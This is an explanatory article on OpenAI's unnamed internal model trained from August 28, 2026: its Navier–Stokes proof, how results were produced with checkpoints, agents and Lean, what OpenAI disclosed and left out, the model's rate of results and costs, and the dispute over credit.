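# OpenAI's internal model that began training on August 28, 2026

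## What are reasoning models, training runs and machine-checked proofs?

On August 28, 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began training a large language model that it has not named. Eight days later, with training still under way, copies of the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. By September 21, OpenAI said the model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing mathematical problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) described the model as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model the company had started releasing to the public five days earlier.

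How remarkable this is depends on what a lab can do with a model before training ends, and on what counts as "resolved".

### From predicting text to writing proofs

A language model uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and companies charge by the token. OpenAI's release page *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's prices as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words.

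Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text and other data, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. The model learns enough mathematics to continue a mathematical text plausibly, but a plausible proof may well be wrong. Developers address this in later stages. They train the model on examples of good answers, teach it to follow instructions and respect limits, and apply reinforcement learning, which matters most here.

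Alex Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, explained the principle in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025): repeatedly reward good behavior and penalize bad until the good behavior becomes more likely. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and a grader scores each one. The grader can be a person, another model, or a simple program that compares the final answer with a known one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make what it wrote in high-scoring attempts more probable, and the cycle repeats with other problems. This method doesn't require anyone to show the model how to solve a problem, but it does require a reliable way to grade a very large number of attempts. For proofs, that looked like a serious obstacle until the middle of 2025. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," the mathematician Terence Tao said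 that June, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

This kind of training produces a reasoning model. Before it answers, the model writes out a long stretch of working, splitting the problem into steps, checking what it has done and dropping approaches that fail. This working uses tokens, and therefore computing power. Inference compute, which OpenAI's researchers usually call "test-time compute", is the computing a model uses while it works on a problem, as opposed to the computing used to train it. A lab can increase it by letting the model think for hours instead of minutes, or by running many attempts in parallel. It can also run copies of the model as agents, which work through a task in many steps and can use tools. OpenAI's agents in September could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to one another. A model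 may fail at a problem with one hour of thinking and solve it with a thousand, with no change to its weights, so what it can solve depends partly on how much inference compute it is given.

The weights change constantly during training, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals. Each checkpoint is a complete working model that a lab can load onto other machines and test on benchmarks or unsolved problems while training continues. OpenAI does this routinely, testing its models on open research problems "during development", according to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI moved its agents to a further trained version partway through.

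A model can therefore produce results before its training is finished. It is less clear what began on August 28. OpenAI wrote that it had been "training" the model since then, which could mean the start of pretraining or the start of a later stage on top of an existing model. The company also wrote of a "step change" in the model's performance by September 1, four days later, which is much easier to explain if pretraining was already complete.

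### Resolving a problem, or making progress on it

An open problem is a precise mathematical question that nobody has answered with a proof. Senén Barro Ameneiro, who directs a research center at the University of Santiago de Compostela, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* that research problems differ from contest problems because no one knows in advance whether they have a solution.

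Open problems also vary widely in difficulty, so a count of solved problems means little without some idea of which ones they were. The research group Epoch AI keeps a collection of open problems, and for its *FrontierMath* it asked the contributing mathematicians how many people had seriously tried each problem and how long the best-placed mathematician, working full time, would need for an even chance of solving it. The estimates ranged from 2–4 people to 50–100, and from a few weeks to 3–10 years.

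To resolve a problem is to prove or disprove the statement as posed. Partial results count as progress, such as a proof that covers only special cases or a tighter bound on a number whose exact value is unknown. For example, the best known result on prime gaps for more than a decade was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently cut this to 240, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra then helped bring it down to 186. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs lie exactly 2 apart, so the new bound is substantial progress but does not resolve the conjecture.

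In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A rescaled grid does slightly better, giving *n* raised to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a constant and the added fraction shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could beat this by much, so the exponent would always approach 1. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20, 2026 that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014, which is tiny but does not shrink as *n* grows, as the conjecture required. This settles the conjecture but leaves Erdős's original question open. The best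 upper bound is still of the order of *n*^(4/3), which three mathematicians proved in 1984, and the true maximum could lie anywhere between the two bounds.

Headlines tend to lose this distinction, and OpenAI has had to revise its own wording. When it published ten new results in August 2026, it first wrote that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It changed the text after mathematicians complained, and the revised version, quoted by Human Progress, describes each result as one that "resolves or makes substantial progress on" its problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large release of the August 28 model's results on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems in that release as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

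### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a theorem and every step of its proof in a form that a computer can check. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms, definitions or results already proved. Writers can type "sorry" to leave a gap while drafting, so a finished proof must not contain the word. Mathematicians often call the finished file a certificate, and anyone can check it again without having to trust the model that wrote it.

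Translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than the proof's length suggests. The model's proof on unit distances took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code. Epoch AI explained that this was mostly because the argument relies on a deep theorem that Lean's standard library did not yet contain. A paper can cite such a theorem in a line, but the Lean version had to include a proof of it from first principles.

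The kernel cannot detect whether a problem was translated into Lean incorrectly. Suppose an open problem asks for whole-number solutions to an equation, and whoever translates it forgets to exclude zero. Lean will then accept "all zeros" as a solution, and the certificate will be valid but worthless. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, as SiliconANGLE noted in *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). Lean also cannot check whether a result is new, whether it matters, or whether somebody else deserves credit for the main idea.

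### OpenAI's record before the August 28 model

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model took the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, under the same conditions as the contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or tools. It solved five of the six problems. Three former medalists graded its proofs and gave it 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Of the 630 human contestants, 26 scored higher. Google DeepMind's system got the same score as OpenAI's. The Decoder reported that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold by the end of that year below 20%, though on slightly stricter criteria. The result added evidence that reinforcement learning could produce long proofs, which have no single final answer to check against. More inference compute also helped. Sheryl Hsu, who worked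 on the project with Wei, told Scientific American that extending the model's thinking time from minutes to hours had brought surprising gains.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. It had found existing solutions in papers that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the main database of these problems, did not know about. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. A proof checker can't detect that a problem listed as open has already been solved in the literature. In February 2026 OpenAI spent a week attempting the First Proof set of research problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the attempt a "chaotic sprint", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*.

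**May 2026.** The unit distance result had much stronger support. A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, in which the Fields medalist Tim Gowers called it "a milestone in AI mathematics". Quanta Magazine, in *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, singled out the problem among the thousands Erdős posed as both simple to explain and mathematically deep. By OpenAI's account, this was the first time an AI had solved, on its own, a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics. The general-purpose model had no special training for mathematics, and its main idea came from algebraic number theory, a field far from the geometry of points in a plane. OpenAI had been trying the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and this was the one it solved.

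Ten results from an internal version of Astra appeared on August 1, 2026, each with a Lean certificate. The best known concerns groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. Mathematicians had wondered since 1999 whether every group is "sofic", meaning roughly that shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate it, and Astra constructed one that is not. Others were improved bounds, including one on how densely spheres can pack in very high dimensions. Bloom rated the batch above the unit distance result.

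OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 in total at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, instead took the figure to be under $2,000 for each problem. Either sum is small compared with a mathematician's salary, but neither includes the cost of failed attempts. Barro Ameneiro compared the $2,000 to the price of a winning lottery ticket, quoted without the cost of all the losing ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success, including Millennium Prize problems, but had not spent much on any of them.

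Two complaints followed, and both have some merit. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, which OpenAI's paper presented as its own. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge traced the key step in the proof about groups to a combination of ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The objections make the results look like a smaller advance on the existing literature than OpenAI first suggested, though neither makes the theorems false.

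The other complaint was the missing comparison with existing models. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, a model his company had already released. Within a day it had solved five of them with a generic prompt and no internet access. The blogger thezvi collected reactions in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, including that of the mathematician Elliot Glazer, who suspected that Astra was not a step change and that OpenAI had simply made a concerted effort to get results from it. That may be too harsh. Alpöge knew that an AI had just solved all ten problems, which is a great advantage over choosing problems without knowing whether an AI can solve them. And Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker form of one of the ten theorems in 2016, had tried GPT-5.5 on the full version a month earlier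 and got very little out of it. Still, existing models probably already had some of the ability that looked new in August, but nobody had tested them for it.

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organizations and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and developers. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI had held the model back for extra safety testing because of its hacking abilities. The release gave the public a new point of comparison for mathematical ability. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems with known answers, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 83%. That score leaves almost no room for improvement, so a stronger model can show its advantage only on problems that nobody has solved. Two days before the release, OpenAI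 had set the August 28 model to work on every Millennium Prize problem still open.

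## What did OpenAI disclose about the model, and how fast did its results come?

The public learned of the August 28 model on September 8, when OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof. The announcement was mostly about fluids, with only a few sentences on the model. OpenAI said that it had been training the model since August 28, that the model's performance on the company's benchmarks was "unprecedented", and that it was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Training was continuing, and performance was still improving. On September 21 the company added that the model had resolved more than 100 other problems, and on October 6 it published 372 results. Dividing these counts by the number of days since August 28 gives an average rate, but that rate is hard to interpret.

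### The September 8 statement

OpenAI said it was discussing an unreleased model to "inform the world about the pace of AI progress". Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reported that OpenAI did not intend to claim the $1 million prize and instead presented the proof as evidence of how quickly its best systems were improving. OpenAI sells AI models and benefits from that impression, so it matters which parts of the story an outsider could check.

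OpenAI said it launched its effort on September 1 because of rumors that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize problems and because of "the step change in performance of our internal model". "Step change" could mean that the model improved sharply during its first four days of training, or that it was much better than Astra. The second reading fits better with OpenAI's September 8 post on X, which called the model "a step-function improvement on many benchmarks". If so, the phrase describes the difference between two models and doesn't show how much the August 28 model improved between August 28 and September 1. OpenAI's only statement about change during training is that performance "continues to improve", and it gave no number.

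OpenAI did not name the benchmarks either, though Astra's scores rule some out. On Astra's release page, OpenAI reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Like Astra's FrontierMath score, these leave a successor almost no room to improve. There was more room on tests such as OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer and on which Astra scored 72.6%. The "many benchmarks" must therefore be tests of that sort, or internal ones that OpenAI has not published. Without the names, nobody outside the company can tell how large the improvement was, or whether it extended far beyond mathematics.

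### The September 21 statement

OpenAI disclosed the model in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, which is mainly about how to release results responsibly. The company began training the model on August 28, 2026. By the time of publication, the model had solved Navier–Stokes and over 100 other long-standing problems from "most areas of mathematics". This speed surprised even OpenAI's own mathematicians and started a discussion inside the company about how to prepare the field for what was coming.

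OpenAI reworded its August announcement after publishing it, so copies made at the time help confirm what it announced and when. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) quoted the central sentences on September 21, and The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) reported the same claims the next day. Both relied on OpenAI's post, so they don't confirm that the claims were true. The mathematicians of AGMAI, the independent group that was to advise on the release, were careful to attribute the claim to OpenAI, writing on their website that it had reported "a large number of significant results" produced by its model.

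The results surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians, which is some evidence that they came unusually fast, since these mathematicians had presumably followed Astra's development, including the ten results of August 1, and had already seen fast progress. But their surprise also depends on what they expected. OpenAI published no forecast, so we don't know whether they expected five solutions by late September or fifty.

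### The chart behind "pace of its progress"

In the September 21 post, the words "pace of its progress" link back to the Navier–Stokes page, to a comparison of Astra and the August 28 model on open mathematical problems. The comparison is almost certainly not a record of how the model had improved over the previous three weeks.

The chart was already about two weeks old by the time of the September 21 post. The Chinese financial news outlet Yicai described a chart of this kind in *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), roughly "OpenAI's internal model brute-forces a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours". The article appeared at 5:11 a.m. on September 9 in Beijing, which was still the afternoon of September 8 in the United States, so OpenAI published the chart on the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement. Unless the company has since updated it, the chart contains nothing from the 13 days before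 the September 21 post, when the model may have solved many of its 100 problems.

The chart also probably doesn't plot anything against the date. Yicai reported each model's highest success rate on a selected set of open problems, which suggests that the chart has several points for each model. Astra was a finished product by then, so its points are more likely to represent different amounts of inference compute than different days of training. If so, the chart is evidence that the August 28 model was much better than Astra at open problems by September 8, but it can't show how quickly the model reached that level.

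The chart shows a success rate above zero, so the model had probably solved some of these problems by September 8. On that day OpenAI described only two solved problems in any detail: Navier–Stokes and a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. So at least some of the "more than 100" had probably been solved before OpenAI mentioned them.

### What OpenAI left out

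OpenAI has not named the model. On September 8, it called it "a new internal model" on its website and a "next-generation model" on X. In the October 6 release, OpenAI called it an "internal frontier model" and did not repeat the August 28 date. Only a link from those words to the Navier–Stokes page identifies it in that release as the same model.

The September statements also left out:

- the model's size, meaning how many weights it has, and its architecture
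- the data OpenAI trained it on
- how much computing power the training used
- which stage of training began on August 28
- which benchmarks showed the step change
- which checkpoint produced which result
- the list of the more than 100 problems

OpenAI did not disclose the training stage or the computing power, the two omissions that matter most for judging the pace. Eight days of training from scratch would be a very different achievement from eight days spent improving a model that had already trained for months. Days are also a poor measure of training, because a lab that runs 500,000 chips for a week does fifty times as much training as one that runs 10,000 of the same chips. "Since August 28" could therefore describe a small training run or an enormous one. The model's size would help an outsider estimate the training compute, but would be of little use by itself.

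Some of this silence is normal for an unreleased model. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day Astra's release began. A system card describes how a model behaves and how its developer tested it. The card's section on data and training starts on page 6 and ends by page 7, while the safety tests that follow fill more than 60 pages. If OpenAI releases the August 28 model with a similar card, readers will probably learn much more about its safety than about its training.

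OpenAI wrote only of "training" for the August 28 model, whereas Astra's release page credited that model to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". OpenAI also didn't disclose a price. Willison pointed out that outsiders don't know the model's cost structure, so any dollar figure has to use another model's prices.

On October 6, OpenAI published the model's results, ten summaries of its reasoning, estimates of the computing used for solutions, and statistics on how many problems it had attempted. The release did not explain how OpenAI made the model, and the announcement did not mention whether training had finished.

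### The timeline

The table counts August 28 as day 0.

| Date (2026) | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 28 | 0 | OpenAI begins training the model |
| September 1 | 4 | OpenAI launches the first agents on the Millennium Prize problems |
| September 3 | 6 | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| September 5 | 8 | The agents resolve Navier–Stokes |
| September 6 | 9 | GPT-6 Astra completes the Lean version of the proof |
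| September 8 | 11 | OpenAI announces the proof and the model |
| September 21 | 24 | OpenAI announces more than 100 other resolved problems |
| October 6 | 39 | OpenAI publishes 372 result families |

The dates of the first week are consistent. OpenAI wrote that the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and that the Lean work took another 17 hours, for a total of about four days and nine hours. If the Lean work followed directly, an effort that ran from September 1 to September 6 must have started after about 3 p.m. on the first day and finished by about 9 a.m. on the last.

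An outside account supports the end of this timeline. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who was working on closely related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI asked at 12:45 on Sunday, September 6, to meet him "at any point today". That afternoon he learned that an internal OpenAI model had a proof for Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster is in a dispute with OpenAI over credit and has no reason to make its timeline look better. His account shows that OpenAI was claiming a proof by day 9, though it doesn't prove that the Lean check was complete.

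The August 28 start date has no such support, since only OpenAI can confirm it, and every "day" in the table depends on it. There is no particular reason to think the date is false.

OpenAI launched its agents on September 1, four days after training began, because of a rumor, not because a test had shown that the model was ready for Millennium Prize problems. "We were curious if ours could do it too," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X, as quoted by Axios. If the rumor had arrived on September 10, the model would have had 13 days of training before its first attempt, and the same result would look less sudden. The model might also have succeeded with less training, so day 8 is an upper limit on how much training after August 28 it needed to solve the problem, given the very large number of agents OpenAI used.

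The August 28 model found the proof, and Astra, an older model, translated it into Lean for the check on day 9. The Lean check is therefore not evidence about the August 28 model's abilities.

### Results per day

The September 21 count averages more than 4 resolved problems a day (100 / 24 ≈ 4.2), and the October 6 count averages about 9.5 results a day (372 / 39). The second count exceeds the first by up to 272 results over the 15 days between the announcements, or about 18 a day. The model seems to have become more than four times as productive within a few weeks.

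Much of that apparent acceleration comes from a change in what OpenAI counted. In September it counted problems that the model had "resolved". In October, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), it counted results that "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems, and it included theoretical computer science as well as mathematics. The 372 are also "result families", each of which groups a main result with its supporting papers, consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI classified 63% of the problems in the release as fully solved, according to Leech and colleagues. That is about 234, which is the better number to compare with September's.

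| Period | Count | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 28 to September 21 | more than 100 resolved | 24 | more than 4.2 |
| August 28 to October 6 | 372 result families | 39 | 9.5 |
| August 28 to October 6 | about 234 fully solved | 39 | 6.0 |
| September 21 to October 6 | up to about 134 more fully solved | 15 | up to 8.9 |

In similar units, the rate rose from about 4 problems a day to at most 9. Even this increase may not be real, because "more than 100" is a minimum. If the exact number on September 21 was 144, the model solved 6 problems a day both before and after that date. A company with 144 solved problems might well choose a bigger round number, but "more than 100" would still be true. On the other hand, if OpenAI was less strict in September about what it called "resolved", the true September count was lower and the later increase was larger.

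Another source of error is that the dates are those of announcements. The Navier–Stokes proof was published three days after its discovery. The delay was probably longer for many results in the October release, since OpenAI had to assemble hundreds of papers and took advice from AGMAI on how to publish them. Some of the 372 results may have been among the "more than 100", and others may have been finished soon after September 21. The starting date is also questionable. If the model first tried an open problem on September 1, the averages should use 20 and 35 days instead of 24 and 39, which raises them to more than 5 and about 10.6 results a day.

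### Why this is not a learning speed

Even if all these counts and dates were exact, they would not measure how fast the model was learning. To measure that, OpenAI would have to test successive checkpoints on the same problems with the same amount of inference compute, and record how the success rate changed with training. The number of problems solved per day also depends on how many OpenAI tried per day, which it has not disclosed.

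Suppose a model solves one in ten of the problems it tries. If its developers increase the number of new problems it tries from 50 to 500 a day, the number it solves rises from about 5 to about 50 a day, even though its weights haven't changed.

OpenAI could easily have made changes on that scale. It said the average October result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so 372 results come to about 1,100 hours. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and such attempts can run in parallel. The Navier–Stokes effort had a group of around 10,000 agents running at once, so with similar resources OpenAI could probably have run all the successful attempts within a day. Failed attempts would add to the total, but they could also run in parallel.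 The spread of results over weeks may have depended more on how quickly people could choose problems, start attempts and check what came back than on computing.

The order in which OpenAI tried the problems also affects the daily count. If researchers began with the problems that looked easiest, the count would tend to fall as those ran out, even while the model was improving. On September 1 they began with the most famous problems, so the count would tend to rise when they moved on to easier ones. OpenAI put a large share of its first week's effort into one extremely hard problem, so a low count for that week isn't evidence that the model was weak.

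The same difficulty affects the comparison with Astra. The increase from ten results on August 1 to more than 100 seven weeks later does not establish a tenfold improvement. Astra's total was probably higher than ten, since OpenAI described those results as "a selection", and the company has not said how many problems it gave Astra. OpenAI may also have looked much harder for solvable problems in September, after the summer's results had shown how many there were to find. The September 8 chart is a better guide to the difference between the two models because OpenAI tested both on the same selected set.

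## How was the Navier–Stokes proof found while the model was still training?

OpenAI published a fairly full account of the four-day Navier–Stokes effort, covering how many agents took part, how long they worked, and what the researchers did.

### What the model proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

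Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time (a blowup, or singularity). In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but nobody knew whether they always stay smooth.

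Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official problem description for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize. It contains four statements, and proving any one of them settles the problem. In statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. A covers a fluid that fills infinite space, and B covers one that repeats periodically in space. In statements C and D, which cover the same two settings, a flow with a smooth start and a smooth outside force can break down.

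The August 28 model proved C and D. In its example, a smooth force sets a fluid at rest in motion, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward, and OpenAI compared its stretched shape to spaghetti.

The official problem requires the force f to stay smooth even when the flow blows up. You can take any flow that blows up and solve the equation for the f that produces it, but that f will normally blow up as well. Near the center of the vortex, the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity become enormous, and they have to cancel so precisely that only a smooth force is left. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the proof is 166 pages long.

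Many specialists care more about the case without a force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago agreed that the prize problem as written was settled, but he told Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that "the most important problem is unsolved." On September 17 three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot produce a blowup without a force. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge, the two mathematicians in the credit dispute with OpenAI, released a proof of blowup for the unforced case, as Terence Tao reported that month.

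### From a rumor to 10,000 agents

On September 1, OpenAI heard a rumor that Anthropic had solved two Millennium Prize problems, including Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, described the rumor at a press briefing covered in The Deep View's *A future OpenAI model is already breaking new ground*. The rumor was wrong about Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Anthropic's Alpöge had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which OpenAI learned only after it had a Navier–Stokes proof.

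OpenAI started agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. It divided the agents into groups of various sizes, and agents could exchange messages within their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove statements A and B, which say that smooth solutions always exist, while others worked on C and D, which say the opposite, so the researchers didn't have to guess the answer.

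They also included some easier problems, such as whether solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. These equations leave out viscosity, which tends to smooth out a fluid's motion, so a blowup should be easier to find. Nearly 100 agents found one after about 50 hours, which surprised the researchers.

OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was its best chance. It moved agents from the other Millennium Prize problems and put the Euler proof in their prompts. Bubeck said the company chose to "pull together all of our compute" for this one question. If the Euler group started at the same time as the first agents, the move came around hour 50 and left about 38 hours for the concentrated effort.

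During the run, OpenAI switched the agents to a newer checkpoint of the model, one that had been trained further. A new checkpoint can continue earlier work by reading the notes, code, messages and working that the agents have saved as text. OpenAI did not disclose when it made the switch, how much extra training the new checkpoint had received, or whether the agents became noticeably better. The proof therefore can't be credited to any single checkpoint. An older one may have had the main idea and a newer one may have worked out the details, or the newer one may have done nearly everything that mattered.

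The last change was to share ideas between groups. Researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful insights, then wrote them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

That group finished on Saturday, September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

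### Tokens, messages and dollars

OpenAI gave token and message totals for Navier–Stokes and for all the problems together. The rest of this table follows from those totals and Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens.

| | Navier–Stokes | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | about 130 billion | about 170 billion | about 300 billion |
| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 2.2 million | 4.9 million |
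| Tokens per message | 48,000 | 77,000 | 61,000 |
| Cost of output at Astra's price | $6.5 million | $8.5 million | $15 million |

The 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, an average of 13 million tokens each, or nearly 10 million English words. Each agent therefore wrote about 41 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a large commercial model, which suggests that the agents were writing more or less constantly. Each one sent about 270 messages, or one every 20 minutes.

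A single agent writing at that speed would have needed about 100 years to produce the same amount of text. Finishing in 88 hours therefore depended heavily on how many copies OpenAI could run at once.

These averages are rough, because OpenAI described the group only as "on the order of" 10,000 agents. The average would be 26 million tokens per agent with 5,000 agents and 6.5 million with 20,000. The 130 billion tokens may include the work of other groups that tried Navier–Stokes and failed. Many agents presumably joined only after the Euler result. If all 10,000 had worked for just the last 38 hours, each would have written about 95 tokens a second.

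The Euler proof was far cheaper. It took 5,000 agent-hours (100 agents working for 50 hours), while the Navier–Stokes proof took 880,000 (10,000 agents working for 88 hours). At 41 tokens a second, the Euler agents would have written about 740 million tokens, which would cost roughly $37,000 at Astra's price. This is only an estimate, because OpenAI gave no separate token count for Euler.

The real cost of the Navier–Stokes run is unknown. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Bubeck put it at several million dollars, which fits the $6.5 million in the table. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI representatives said at the company's press conference that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. Willison got the same figure by multiplying all 300 billion tokens by Astra's price,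 so the $15 million probably covers every problem OpenAI tried that week.

The August 28 model may cost more or less to run than Astra, and a public price normally includes some profit. The table also leaves out the cost of the tokens the agents read, which is $10 per million at Astra's prices. Agents that work in large groups read a lot. If they read ten tokens for every one they wrote, reading would add $13 million to the Navier–Stokes bill before any discounts. Most of the results OpenAI published in October needed only one agent and far less computing.

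### What the researchers chose and what the model did

The proof apparently took more human work than the first reports suggested. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* relayed an allegation from Buckmaster that OpenAI had finished the proof "with a single prompt", and Bubeck had texted Alpöge that it took "very little human input". Buckmaster later wrote that this turned out not to be true, and OpenAI's own account largely supports him.

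The researchers chose the problems and divided them into versions. They added the Euler problem, which mathematicians already regarded as a step toward Navier–Stokes. After the Euler proof, they focused entirely on one problem, gave the agents that proof to build on, switched the checkpoint and arranged for ideas to be shared. These decisions required good judgment about where to search.

The mathematics seems to have come from the agents. In TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck said that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and they could not have contributed much to the argument. This is plausible, since the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results and Codex did the consolidating. But without the agents' logs, an outsider can't tell how strongly those prompts steered the winning group.

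The agents also had published mathematics to build on. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician at an institute in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to cause blowups with an outside force. As Quanta Magazine explained, they combine an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a cascade that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough. By 2023 they had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force, but they still had to make the force smooth. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Popular AI noted that OpenAI's paper places its construction in this line of work. The model therefore completed an existing strategy that its inventors had not been able to complete.

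The run is good evidence that the August 28 model can carry out a very long and difficult argument as part of a large system. It is much weaker evidence about what a single agent could do, which part of the system was essential, or how much of the success was due to this model in particular. During the 88 hours, OpenAI changed the prompts, the number of agents, the checkpoint and the flow of information between groups, but it reported no run that left out one of these changes.

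OpenAI also didn't report giving Astra the same problem with 10,000 agents. It had tried Millennium Prize problems before August without spending much on them, so budget may explain part of the apparent difference between the models. The run also doesn't establish a success rate. OpenAI reported no solutions to the other Millennium Prize problems from that week, but it had taken agents away from them and so never made a comparable attempt.

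Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that a week earlier the company was "definitely" not expecting to have a solution. That suggests the result exceeded what OpenAI had inferred from its benchmarks, although at that point it also had not planned to spend millions of dollars trying.

### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach for about a year, with a lot of help from Claude and Codex. Progress was slow until August 15, when they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. By August 22 they had verified the result in Lean. They were trying to turn a barely readable AI-generated proof into a proper paper when the rumors began. They posted their results just before midnight on September 7, about half a day before OpenAI's announcement.

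Buckmaster's main complaint is about how OpenAI came to work on the same thing. Almost nobody else he knew of was trying to solve the problem with a smooth force, and he didn't think a model would find that route in a few days from the problem statement alone. When OpenAI told him that its proof was "forced", he wrote, "it was a bright red flag". He also objected to how the company treated the two of them. By his account, Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and Buckmaster was asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when he said he would go public.

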